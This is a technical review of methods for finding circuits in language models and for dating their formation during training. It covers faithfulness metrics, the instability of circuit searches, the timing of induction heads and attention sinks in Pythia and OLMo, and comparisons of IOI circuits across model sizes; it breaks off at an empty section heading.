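Tigges and colleagues build a circuit by greedily adding the connections with the highest absolute scores. The circuit can therefore include connections that work against the right answer as well as those that support it. To test a circuit, they patch every connection outside it with its activation from the corrupted prompt. The circuit passes if it achieves at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

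A binary search for the smallest circuit that passes the faithfulness test starts with a range from one connection to 5% of the total and halves the range after each test. In a graph of 32,491 connections, the upper limit is 1,624 and the search takes about 11 tests. The search works if faithfulness rises steadily with circuit size; otherwise, it can miss a smaller circuit that would pass.

The 5% limit is stricter for some models than for others. Makou and colleagues count 80,581 connections in Pythia 410M but only 10,009 in Pythia 1B, which is larger but has fewer layers and heads. The limit therefore allows about 4,000 connections in Pythia 410M and about 500 in Pythia 1B.

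"80% of performance" also needs a definition. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on the clean prompts and −3 on the corrupted ones, and the circuit alone has 2. The simple ratio is 2/3, or 67%. Hanna and colleagues instead measure how far the circuit gets from the corrupted score towards the clean one:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 83%

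The same circuit fails an 80% threshold by one formula and passes it by the other.

The search yields a list of connections but doesn't show what each one does. Tigges and colleagues therefore scored each head in the circuit for four known functions, including induction and name moving, and added up the scores at each checkpoint. For indirect object identification, they also used path patching to check whether the heads still fed into one another in the expected order. At each stage of the circuit, they divided the effect of the identified heads by the effect of all the heads that could contribute. A low percentage would mean that unidentified heads had taken over.

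### Scoring heads for a known function

A researcher who knows what to look for can skip the search and score every head directly. The usual measure for induction heads is the prefix-matching score, which Olsson and colleagues introduced. In the version that Tigges and colleagues use, the model reads a random sequence followed by a copy of it. The score is a head's average attention from each token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence.

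The invented figures below compare two attention heads on the six tokens A B C A B C. One is a fairly strong induction head, and the other spreads its attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones.

| Position | Token | Position to attend to | Induction head | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 2 (B, which followed A) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | 3 (C, which followed B) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
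| 6 | C | 4 (A, which followed C) | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| **Score** | | | **0.70** | **0.21** |

A duplicate-token head would attend to positions 1, 2 and 3, and a previous-token head to positions 3, 4 and 5, so both would score zero. Even attention scores as high as 0.21 only because the sequence is so short. With 50 random tokens followed by a copy of them, its score falls to 0.014.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) accounts for this baseline by dividing a head's attention to the target by the attention it would give under an even spread. A head counts as part of the induction circuit if the ratio is at least 50, which in a sequence of 256 tokens means about 20% of its attention. Xu set this threshold on Pythia 410M and then checked it on three larger models by ablation. In Pythia 1B, three heads met the threshold, and ablating them produced 94% of the effect of ablating the larger set selected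 by a looser threshold. The check is weaker than that percentage suggests because the three models' performance on these synthetic sequences was only 1.0% to 4.8% before ablation, which left little to remove.

Head scores are easy to compute because one batch of text is enough to score every head, without corrupted prompts or gradients. But they detect only functions that someone has already described. The prefix-matching score also tests only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head, since it measures where the head attends but not whether it makes the right token more likely.

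### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually measure how similar two circuits are by their Jaccard overlap, the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If a circuit consists of heads P, Q, R and S at one checkpoint and P, Q, R and T at the next, the two share three of five heads, an overlap of 0.6. Replacing two of the four heads instead of one gives 2/6, or 0.33.

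Circuit size affects the overlap in two ways. A circuit of 50 connections that lies entirely inside one of 100 has an overlap of only 0.5. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 10% of a model's components have an expected overlap of about 0.05, compared with 0.54 for selections of 70%. The measure also applies only within a single training run, because head numbers are arbitrary.

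Even within one model, the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they function alike. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the country a capital belongs to with its circuit for naming categories (diamonds are gems). The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on categories. They concluded that moderate overlap predicts little, and recommended running each circuit on the other's task. Researchers can use the same test between checkpoints of one training run by keeping the connections they found at one checkpoint and testing them at another.

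### Different tools find different circuits

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), to the same tasks and models. RelP uses a modified gradient that preserves the total credit as it passes back through the layers. The five models had 2 to 4 billion weights and came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions and hard science questions.

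Li and Subramani defined a task's circuit as the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from the set-up, since Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of restoring clean activations and EAP-IG to estimate the effect of corrupting them.

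They also tested two properties that a faithfulness score does not measure. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They measured both properties in circuits of whole components and in circuits of single neurons inside the MLP blocks.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
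|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits were task-specific but inconsistent. MLP blocks explain much of this pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The pattern had exceptions. For example, ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not change the models' accuracy on that task.

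Two checkpoints from the same training run may have very similar circuits for a task merely because both circuits include the MLP blocks that every task needs. The circuit for an unrelated task gives a baseline for how much similarity to expect. This problem may be smaller for circuits defined as sets of connections. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks always had an overlap of at least 0.25 in their components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 in their connections.

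An older method, ACDC, works backwards from the model's output and removes each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a set amount. Makou and colleagues compared it with EAP-IG on a copying task in Pythia models. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to recover half the accuracy. A difference in circuit size between two studies may therefore come from their methods. ACDC also involves arbitrary choices. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that changing only the order in which ACDC examines the heads within a layer changes the circuit substantially.

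The faithfulness test is just as sensitive to how it is run. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that can run EAP-IG on six model families by changing only the model's name. In Llama 3.2 1B, its circuit for indirect object identification kept 371 of 528 components. The circuit scored perfectly in the patching test, but only 0.35 when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit and found that replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Makou and colleagues found a larger effect when they examined how many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised the apparent accuracy of one set of connections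 by 85 percentage points.

### Different prompts find different circuits

A researcher who draws a new sample of prompts from the same source will probably find a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew each dataset 100 times, repeated the search with EAP-IG, and found an average overlap of 0.56 between the resulting circuits. Circuits varied less in GPT-2 small than in Llama 3.2 1B, so when comparing models of different sizes, a noisier search in the larger model could be mistaken for a real difference between them.

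When Méloux and colleagues changed the search settings instead of the data, the overlap fell as low as 0.07, between circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one. The nine-connection circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, so it would be unlikely to pass a strict faithfulness test. The extreme figures are therefore better evidence about searches without a faithfulness threshold than about the procedure of Tigges and colleagues. The instability under resampling is harder to dismiss, since even the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation about half its mean. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a variant called CEAP, whose circuits were at least as stable as those of EAP-IG in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. It also recommends a separate search for each sentence template,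 because different templates activate different circuits.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested how well a circuit found on one version of a task works on another, such as a sentence with three names instead of two. It compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Circuits for repeated sequences, the task behind induction heads, worked both ways in all 9 pairs, but those for indirect object identification (IOI) did so in only 3 of 21, so there is better support for claims about "the induction circuit" than for claims about "the IOI circuit".

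Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can combine separate mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, they ran one search on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object was in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But when they searched on each task separately, the two circuits had a faithfulness of only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. The combined search had merged two mechanisms into one circuit by averaging scores over all the prompts.

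Makou and colleagues kept the task and the template fixed and varied only how common the words were. They gave five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a sequence of unrelated words followed by its first five words again. The models had to produce the word that came next in the original sequence. For each model, they ran ACDC on words from four frequency bands and on a mixture weighted by frequency, with three separate samples of each, which gave 75 circuits.

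In all but the smallest model, rarer words gave slightly larger circuits. Two circuits from the same frequency band were also slightly more similar than two from different bands (0.59 against 0.56 in Pythia 160M, and 0.39 against 0.37 in Pythia 1.4B). Most of the variation between circuits appeared even within a single band.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues sorted the connections by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. Connections that appeared in at least three formed a shared core that performed almost as well as the full circuits in every model above 70 million weights. Connections unique to one band could not do the task alone. When added to the connections common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three draws. They seem to be interchangeable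 routes that ACDC happened to keep, rather than connections specialized for rare words.

To check that their tests could have found a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. They confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule, and their tests detected the difference in those models. Their finding of no difference applies only to connections between whole components, because they did not look for specialisation among features inside a component.

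### Checks for a comparison

These results matter when comparing models trained on different texts. Different words are rare in simple stories and in web text, so the same prompts may yield different circuits in a model trained on stories and one trained on web text, even if both copy in the same way. Four precautions help separate real differences from artifacts of the circuit search.

The prompts, metric, scoring method, form of ablation and stopping rule should be the same for every model. Makou and colleagues chose a separate ACDC threshold for each model, and moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. Their results therefore support comparing circuits across word frequencies within a model, but not comparing circuit sizes between models.

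**Matched random ablations.** Removing any group of components can damage a model, so circuit ablations need a control. Li and Subramani ablated random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Xu also matched the layers. In a 51-million-weight model trained on TinyStories with an added task of recalling a code word, ablating the four heads Xu had identified cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Ablating four other heads in the same layer had no effect.

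Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Their own average was only 0.56. Researchers who use fewer resamples can drop connections that don't appear in most of them, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in Makou and colleagues' study. Resampling measures only the noise of the search within a single model, so it does not replace multiple seeds.

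Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. Faithfulness is measured relative to the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. If that gap is only 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the circuit's score moves its faithfulness by 50 percentage points, and almost any set of connections can pass or fail. Li and Subramani had a similar difficulty with checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, whose accuracy was near chance for most of its training. Researchers can set a minimum performance in advance and start interpreting circuits only once the model exceeds it. Prefix-matching scores need no such minimum, because every head has an attention pattern from the first checkpoint.

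## Deciding when a circuit has formed

Much of the research on when circuits form starts from a finding about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much earlier text helped each one predict the next token, by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses was under 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The gap was about the same in small and large models.

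Induction heads appeared in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, where the loss fell faster than it had just before. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. No scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings coincided with it, and small models trained on a different dataset went through it too. When tested on the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models were much better after the change at finishing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

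The fact that induction heads formed at the same time as the improvement does not prove that they caused it, especially since Olsson and colleagues measured their large models at only 15 points in training. They had better evidence for small models. Mixing each key with the previous token's key made the improvement happen earlier in models with two or more layers. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from context. But in larger models, the formation of induction heads and the improvement could have a common cause. The models may learn at this point to pass information from one layer's heads to the next, which induction requires and other mechanisms may require too. The time when a behaviour improves is therefore not necessarily the time when a particular circuit formed.

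### Three criteria for a formation point

Researchers use three main signs to decide when a circuit has formed: an attention head's score crosses a threshold, the curve of that score first bends, or the behaviour itself emerges.

A threshold, such as Xu's cut-off of 50 times even attention, is the simplest, but the choice of level is somewhat arbitrary.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, plot the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and fit three straight segments to the curve: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. They take the point where the first two segments meet as the formation point. This method needs no threshold, but it requires enough checkpoints to fit all three segments, and it marks the start of the rise rather than its completion. Some earlier studies used the steepest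 point of the curve, which comes later.

The two criteria can give different answers about whether a change in training affected when a circuit formed. Suppose the best head's score starts to rise at 50 million tokens in two models, by 0.01 per million tokens in one and 0.005 in the other. A threshold of 0.3 puts the circuit's formation at 80 million tokens in the first model and 110 million in the second, but the first bend puts it at 50 million in both. Aoyama and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how many training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the score rise faster (a rank correlation of 0.93) but had no significant effect on the position of the bend, although that correlation was still −0.64, which is too large to dismiss with so few runs. A comparison between two training texts should therefore report both when the score starts to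 rise and how fast it rises.

The behavioural criterion tests what the whole model does, rather than what individual heads do. For induction, the usual test is to repeat a random sequence and count how often the model's top prediction is correct. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, this accuracy rose later than the head scores, partly because it counts only top predictions. If a model learns enough to move the right token from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second, its accuracy doesn't change. The right token's average rank, which does reflect such progress, improved at about the same time as the head scores. The behavioural criterion measures what most people care about, but a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

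### How batch size and context length set the date

Aoyama and colleagues wanted to predict the formation point before training a model. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 1 billion tokens of English web text, with 50, 125 or 350 million weights and 2, 12 or 24 layers. They saved 30 checkpoints per run, most of them in the first 100 million tokens. In the main series, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences at a fixed context length, then varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a fixed batch size. They excluded the runs with context lengths of 16 or less, where no induction heads formed, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, for a total of 35 models.

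A regression on the logarithms gave the number of updates *U* at which induction heads form, where *B* is the number of sequences per batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence:

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Each update uses *B* × *C* tokens, so multiplying both sides by *B* × *C* gives the number of training tokens *N*:

*N* = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for formation by 23% but increases the number of tokens needed by 55%. With a quarter of Pythia's batch size, formation therefore takes 1.7 times as many updates, rather than the four times as many it would take if the number of tokens were fixed.

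With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, *N* is 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9, or about 46 million tokens. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it is 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1, or about 820 million.

| | Small batches | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences per batch | 16 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per sequence | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Formation point in tokens | 46 million | 820 million |
| Formation point in updates | 2,800 | 390 |
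| Share of the training run | 4.6% of 1 billion tokens | 0.3% of 300 billion tokens |

The number of tokens at which the circuit forms varies 18-fold even when the model size stays the same. With small batches, the circuit forms after far fewer tokens but seven times as many updates.

Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed. The 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in size runs from 26% earlier to 33% later, a small range compared with an 18-fold difference.

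The law's predictions correlate with the observed token counts at *r* = .986, but this figure overstates the law's accuracy. Both the prediction and the observation contain *B* and *C*, which vary enormously across the runs, so even a poor estimate of *U* would produce a strong correlation. In a fairer test, Aoyama and colleagues held out a fifth of the models at a time and predicted their formation points using the law fitted to the rest. The law explained 77% to 93% of the variation in those points.

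They also trained six of the configurations with two more seeds each. The formation point varied by only 2% to 16% between seeds (one standard deviation), so batch size and context length matter far more than the seed. The law was less precise than that. For batches of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts formation at 60 million tokens, but the three seeds averaged 94 million. The law also seems to break down for large batches. It predicts that going from 128 to 512 sequences cuts the number of updates by 40%, but the number fell by only about 16%, from 970 to 810. A refit to the six repeated configurations alone puts the two cases in the table 12-fold apart instead of 18-fold, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

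Using a different measure changes both the date when a circuit appears to form and the apparent effect of batch size. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same type of equation to the first bend in three other curves. The table shows results from two of those fits for the same cases. The second row is based on how much a head's output raises the logit of the right token, and the third is based on the accuracy of the whole model.

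| Curve whose first bend gives the date | Small batches | Pythia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 46 million | 820 million | 18 |
| Head's effect on the right logit | 52 million | 890 million | 17 |
| Accuracy on repeated sequences | 150 million | 950 million | 6 |

In Pythia, the behaviour appears almost as soon as the attention pattern does, but in the model trained with small batches, it appears after about three times as many tokens as the pattern. A researcher who dated one model by its attention heads and the other by its behaviour could put the small-batch model anywhere from 5 to 20 times ahead of Pythia.

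The law matters for models trained on simple stories because they rarely have billions of tokens to learn from. With 64 sequences of 512 tokens per batch, it predicts that induction heads form after about 84 million tokens, well within one pass through the SimpleStories dataset. Olsson and colleagues' figure implies more than four passes. But Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to web text and used one tokenizer for their own runs, and they expect a smaller vocabulary to change when the heads form. They also used the same learning rate and schedule in all those runs, so the law can't be used to predict how either affects timing. Whether induction heads form at all also depends on how often the text repeats itself.

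### Four dates for the same circuit

Published estimates of when induction heads form in Pythia range from under 1 billion to 6 billion training tokens, even though the models share their training text, batch size and context length. Most of the disagreement comes from the criteria for formation and the choice of checkpoints.

| Source | Criterion | Date in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Best head's score starts to rise (predicted by the law) | 0.8 billion |
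| Xu, separate check of Pythia 1B | At least one head passes the threshold of 50 | Between 1.1 and 2.1 billion |
| Tigges and colleagues | Combined score of the heads in the circuit rises | Soon after 2 billion |
| Xu, main analysis of Pythia 1B | At least three heads pass the threshold of 50 | 6 billion |

Tigges and colleagues date a circuit's formation using the summed scores of the heads in that circuit, which mean little at the earliest checkpoints. Their method is therefore less sensitive to the first signs of a rise than a fit to the score of the single best head in the whole model.

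Xu's date of 6 billion tokens is the latest in a wide range of possible dates, because the main analysis uses only 10 of Pythia 1B's 154 checkpoints and none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. The model's strongest induction head scored 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, so it crossed the threshold somewhere in between. A separate check of the score's background noise in the same paper includes the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the best head already scored 125, so at least one head had crossed the threshold by then. Scoring the heads at Pythia's public checkpoints at 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens would narrow down when the second and third heads crossed it.

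All four dates fit the same sequence of events, in which the score starts to rise before 1 billion tokens, one head becomes strong by 2 billion, and others do by 6 billion. A date taken from checkpoints is safer to report as the interval between the last checkpoint that fails the criterion and the first that meets it.

Tigges and colleagues found that circuit components emerged after similar amounts of training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The name-mover heads of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) emerged after 2 to 8 billion training tokens. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series such as the days of the week, appeared at about the same time as induction heads. In each case, the behaviour that depends on the heads improved at the same time or soon after.

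Larger models did not always learn faster. On the IOI task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights improved soonest, while the 6.9 and 12 billion models followed a curve more like that of the 160 million model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads have a maximum speed of formation, whatever the size of the model, and that this limits how fast the behaviour can improve.

These results are good evidence that model size has little effect on when circuits form within Pythia. But because all Pythia models share one batch size and context length, the results aren't evidence that circuits generally form after a fixed number of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' law also predicts similar timing across Pythia's model sizes, but it predicts that the timing would change for the whole family if EleutherAI had used smaller batches. Nobody has fitted such a law for name movers or successor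 heads.

### The order in which parts form

Training times measured in tokens are hard to compare between models, but the order of events within a run doesn't depend on the unit. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this order in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They used a model of about 3 million weights, with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and trained it for 50,000 updates on part of the Pile.

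One group of researchers divided training into stages without first choosing a circuit to look for. They estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training and placed a boundary wherever its curve briefly levelled off. This coefficient is lower when the weights can change more freely without making the loss much worse, which suggests a simpler model. The researchers then checked what the model had learned in each stage.

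| Updates | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved with more context |
| 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no major change |

Previous-token heads came first, as the circuit's structure would suggest, but the parts overlapped in time. The previous-token scores were still rising in the fourth stage. The heads that would later form the circuit had begun to read and write in a shared part of the residual stream during the second stage, when neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed any sign of induction. A criterion based on these connections would therefore date the start of the circuit before update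 6,500, while one based on the completed circuit would give a date near update 17,000.

Wang and colleagues, in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of the same model and found that they developed very similarly. This supports the order of the stages for this architecture and training text. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other architectures or datasets would produce the same stages. The timing certainly differs, since the induction circuit was complete a third of the way through this run but within the first 1–2% of training in Olsson and colleagues' large models.

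Models trained on artificial sequences also go from simple statistics to induction. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), each sequence followed its own random rules for which symbol comes after which. The models first predicted every symbol equally, then used how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and finally switched quickly to using which symbols had followed the current one. The study found evidence that relying on symbol frequency delayed the final switch. When a circuit forms may therefore depend on how well a simpler method already works.

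### When copying comes before suppression

In the IOI task, models seem to learn one part of the solution so long before another that their accuracy falls before it rises. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested whether Pythia models gave a higher logit to the right name or to the repeated one. A model that has learned nothing relevant should be right about half the time. Pythia 160M started near that level, fell to 32% at update 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens) and later rose to nearly 100%. Pythia 410M was also at its worst at update 2,000, and Pythia 1B at update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens).

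The dip recurred in all nine of the other 160-million-parameter runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested. Accuracy fell below 50% in each, and the lowest point averaged 28%. The dip also appeared with different names and sentence templates. Meanwhile, the 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at update 1,000 to 2.68 at update 10,000, so the loss curve did not show that the model was getting worse at this task.

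The researchers trace the dip to two groups of heads that develop at different times. They used one set of prompts to select heads that pushed the early model towards the repeated name. On other prompts, they replaced the output of these heads with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, from −0.75, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger models. When they then changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention, the output shifted towards the new name, so the heads were evidently copying a particular name rather than responding to repetition in general.

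The early model lacks a head that works against the repeated name. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the most important head of this kind directs 93% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second mention of that name. At the low point of the dip, this figure was 0.9%, and 1,000 updates later it was 85%.

Dahiya and Blondin also put this head's final weights into the model from update 2,000 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, closing 35% of the gap to its final value. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is strong evidence that the missing head contributes to the dip. It also shows that other parts of the circuit were incomplete, since more than half the gap remained in two of the three models.

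The dip complicates every criterion for dating this circuit. The low point in the 160-million-parameter model falls within the range of 2 to 8 billion tokens in which Tigges and colleagues saw name-mover heads emerge. A researcher who looked only for heads that copy names could conclude that the circuit was forming as expected, even though the model chose the wrong name two times out of three. An automatic search at that checkpoint would look for connections that reproduce the wrong preference, because faithfulness is relative to the model's own performance. A simple behavioural threshold can also fail, because accuracy starts near 50% and might rise above 50% by chance before the dip. Dahiya and Blondin avoid this by taking the first checkpoint above 50% after the lowest point.

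They found related reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo 1B, though they did not show that the same kinds of heads were responsible. What happened in Olsson and colleagues' models at the first "Mrs Potter" looks similar, since a new ability to copy made their predictions worse where the text did not repeat itself. Why copying develops first is still unknown. A head that suppresses the repeated name may not be useful until other heads have made that name a likely answer. The frequency of different patterns in the training text could also explain the order.

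### Attention sinks form later

Attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token, and induction heads form at different times. Xu counted both at the same checkpoints. OLMo 1B had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads became sinks only by 264 billion, about 11 times as many tokens. OLMoE reached the same thresholds at 20 and 419 billion tokens, a 21-fold difference. Xu concludes that the two kinds of head form in separate transitions, and that "the induction phase transition" is a misleading name for everything that happens to attention early in training.

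The ratio of 10 to 20 depends on comparing when a few induction heads form with when most heads act as sinks. With a lower threshold of 10% of heads acting as sinks, OLMoE reached it at 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count of its first checkpoint. Its induction heads formed at an unknown point before that first checkpoint, so the true ratios could be larger. In Pythia 1B, at least three induction heads and the 10% threshold for sinks both appear at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. Xu's sample has a gap just before that checkpoint, so we can't tell which came first.

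These reservations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between induction heads and sinks in OLMo. The model had three induction heads before 26 billion tokens, but none of its heads counted as sinks at 52 billion. The evidence comes from a single run of each model, so it can't show how much the gap varies between seeds.

In all three models, the first two layers had no sinks at any checkpoint, and the layers just above them developed sinks late or never. In Pythia 1B, sinks first appeared in the middle and later layers. A researcher who tracked only one layer could therefore date the change far too late, or miss it.

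### Whether formation is abrupt

Xu describes the growth of sinks as a sharp phase transition in OLMo 1B and as gradual in the other two models. The study's checkpoints are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the training tokens takes up the same distance. The table uses Xu's counts to compare the growth on that axis with the growth per billion tokens.

| Model | Interval in tokens | Share of heads that are sinks | Rise per doubling of tokens | Rise per billion tokens |
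|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6–80 billion | 10.9% to 46.1% | 10 points | 0.48 points |
| OLMoE | 20–104 billion | 3.5% to 42.2% | 16 points | 0.46 points |
| OLMo 1B | 117–264 billion | 7.4% to 70.3% | 54 points | 0.43 points |

The rise in OLMo was more than three times as steep as in either of the other models per doubling of training tokens, but slightly slower than in both per billion tokens. It looks sharp largely because it came late, when a doubling covers well over 100 billion tokens. These rates are averages, so OLMo's interval could still contain a sudden jump. Anyone could check using the 69 checkpoints that AI2 has published between the two Xu compared.

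The choice of axis affects induction heads in the opposite way. Their window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans about 1,200 updates, but it takes up less than 1% of a linear plot of Pythia's whole run, so any change within it would look like a vertical step. On a logarithmic axis that starts at the first update, the window is one doubling out of 17, which is wide enough to show a slope.

Hoogland and colleagues' stages depend less on the axis. The researchers looked for places where the slope of their curve against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. A point where the curve is exactly flat is flat on any axis, but one where it is only nearly flat may pass the test on one axis and fail it on another.

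The choice of measure can also make a circuit seem to form suddenly. Accuracy stays at zero while the correct token rises through the model's ranking, then jumps when that token reaches first place. Some internal measures rise well before the attention pattern appears. Xu tracked how much each head's output varied across prompts, measured as the number of independent directions it used. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.1 and 0.5 billion training tokens, while the head still showed no preference for the induction target. The rise shows that the head was changing substantially before its induction score moved, though it can't be used to predict that the head will perform induction, because the measure rises for many kinds of specialised head.

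The bump in the loss curve is the best evidence that something really speeds up. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, and this was the only period in Olsson and colleagues' models when the fall became steeper. A logarithmic axis cannot explain this. A falling curve that gets steeper when plotted against the number of tokens also gets steeper when plotted against the logarithm, but the reverse isn't always true. One-layer models, which cannot form the usual induction circuit, had no bump.

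## Comparing circuits between small and large models

Two models of different sizes can share a circuit in three ways. They may use the same algorithm, contain the same kinds of attention head, such as name movers, or have circuits with a similar number of parts at similar depths. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the algorithm is to detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. Evidence for one kind of similarity does not establish the others, because a large model could run a small model's algorithm with ten times as many heads, or use the same kind of head for a different job. So far, models of different sizes often share algorithms and kinds of head, but their circuits usually differ in the number and depth of their parts.

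### The algorithm for indirect object identification

The best evidence for a shared algorithm comes from Tigges and colleagues, who examined the IOI circuit in five Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learns the task. The other models perform about equally well by the end of training, so differences in skill do not confound the comparison.

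They tested for the three steps known from GPT-2 small. In Pythia, copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the wrong name, work alongside the name movers in the last step. They scored each step by the share of the effect that came from the expected heads. Scores were generally above 50% in all five models, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. The same three steps therefore recur across a 17-fold range of sizes. The 160-million-weight model's circuit differed in one detail, relying on induction heads without duplicate-token heads to detect the repetition.

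A head can keep its function but have the opposite effect on the task. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression heads (which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers) lower the logit of the correct name. In Pythia, they help because both names are already likely by the time these heads act, and they suppress the one that has appeared more often, which is the wrong one.

When a step scores just above 50%, heads that do not fit the description still account for almost half of its effect. The test also covers only the steps researchers already knew from GPT-2 small, so a larger model could add a fourth step and still score well. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues found signs of something more complicated in GPT-2 medium.

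The two largest Pythia models learned IOI more slowly than the mid-sized ones, and Tigges and colleagues saw similar learning curves on SciQ, a harder set of science questions. They did not search for circuits in the two largest models, so they could not have detected a change of mechanism at those sizes.

### Successor heads and word-sense heads

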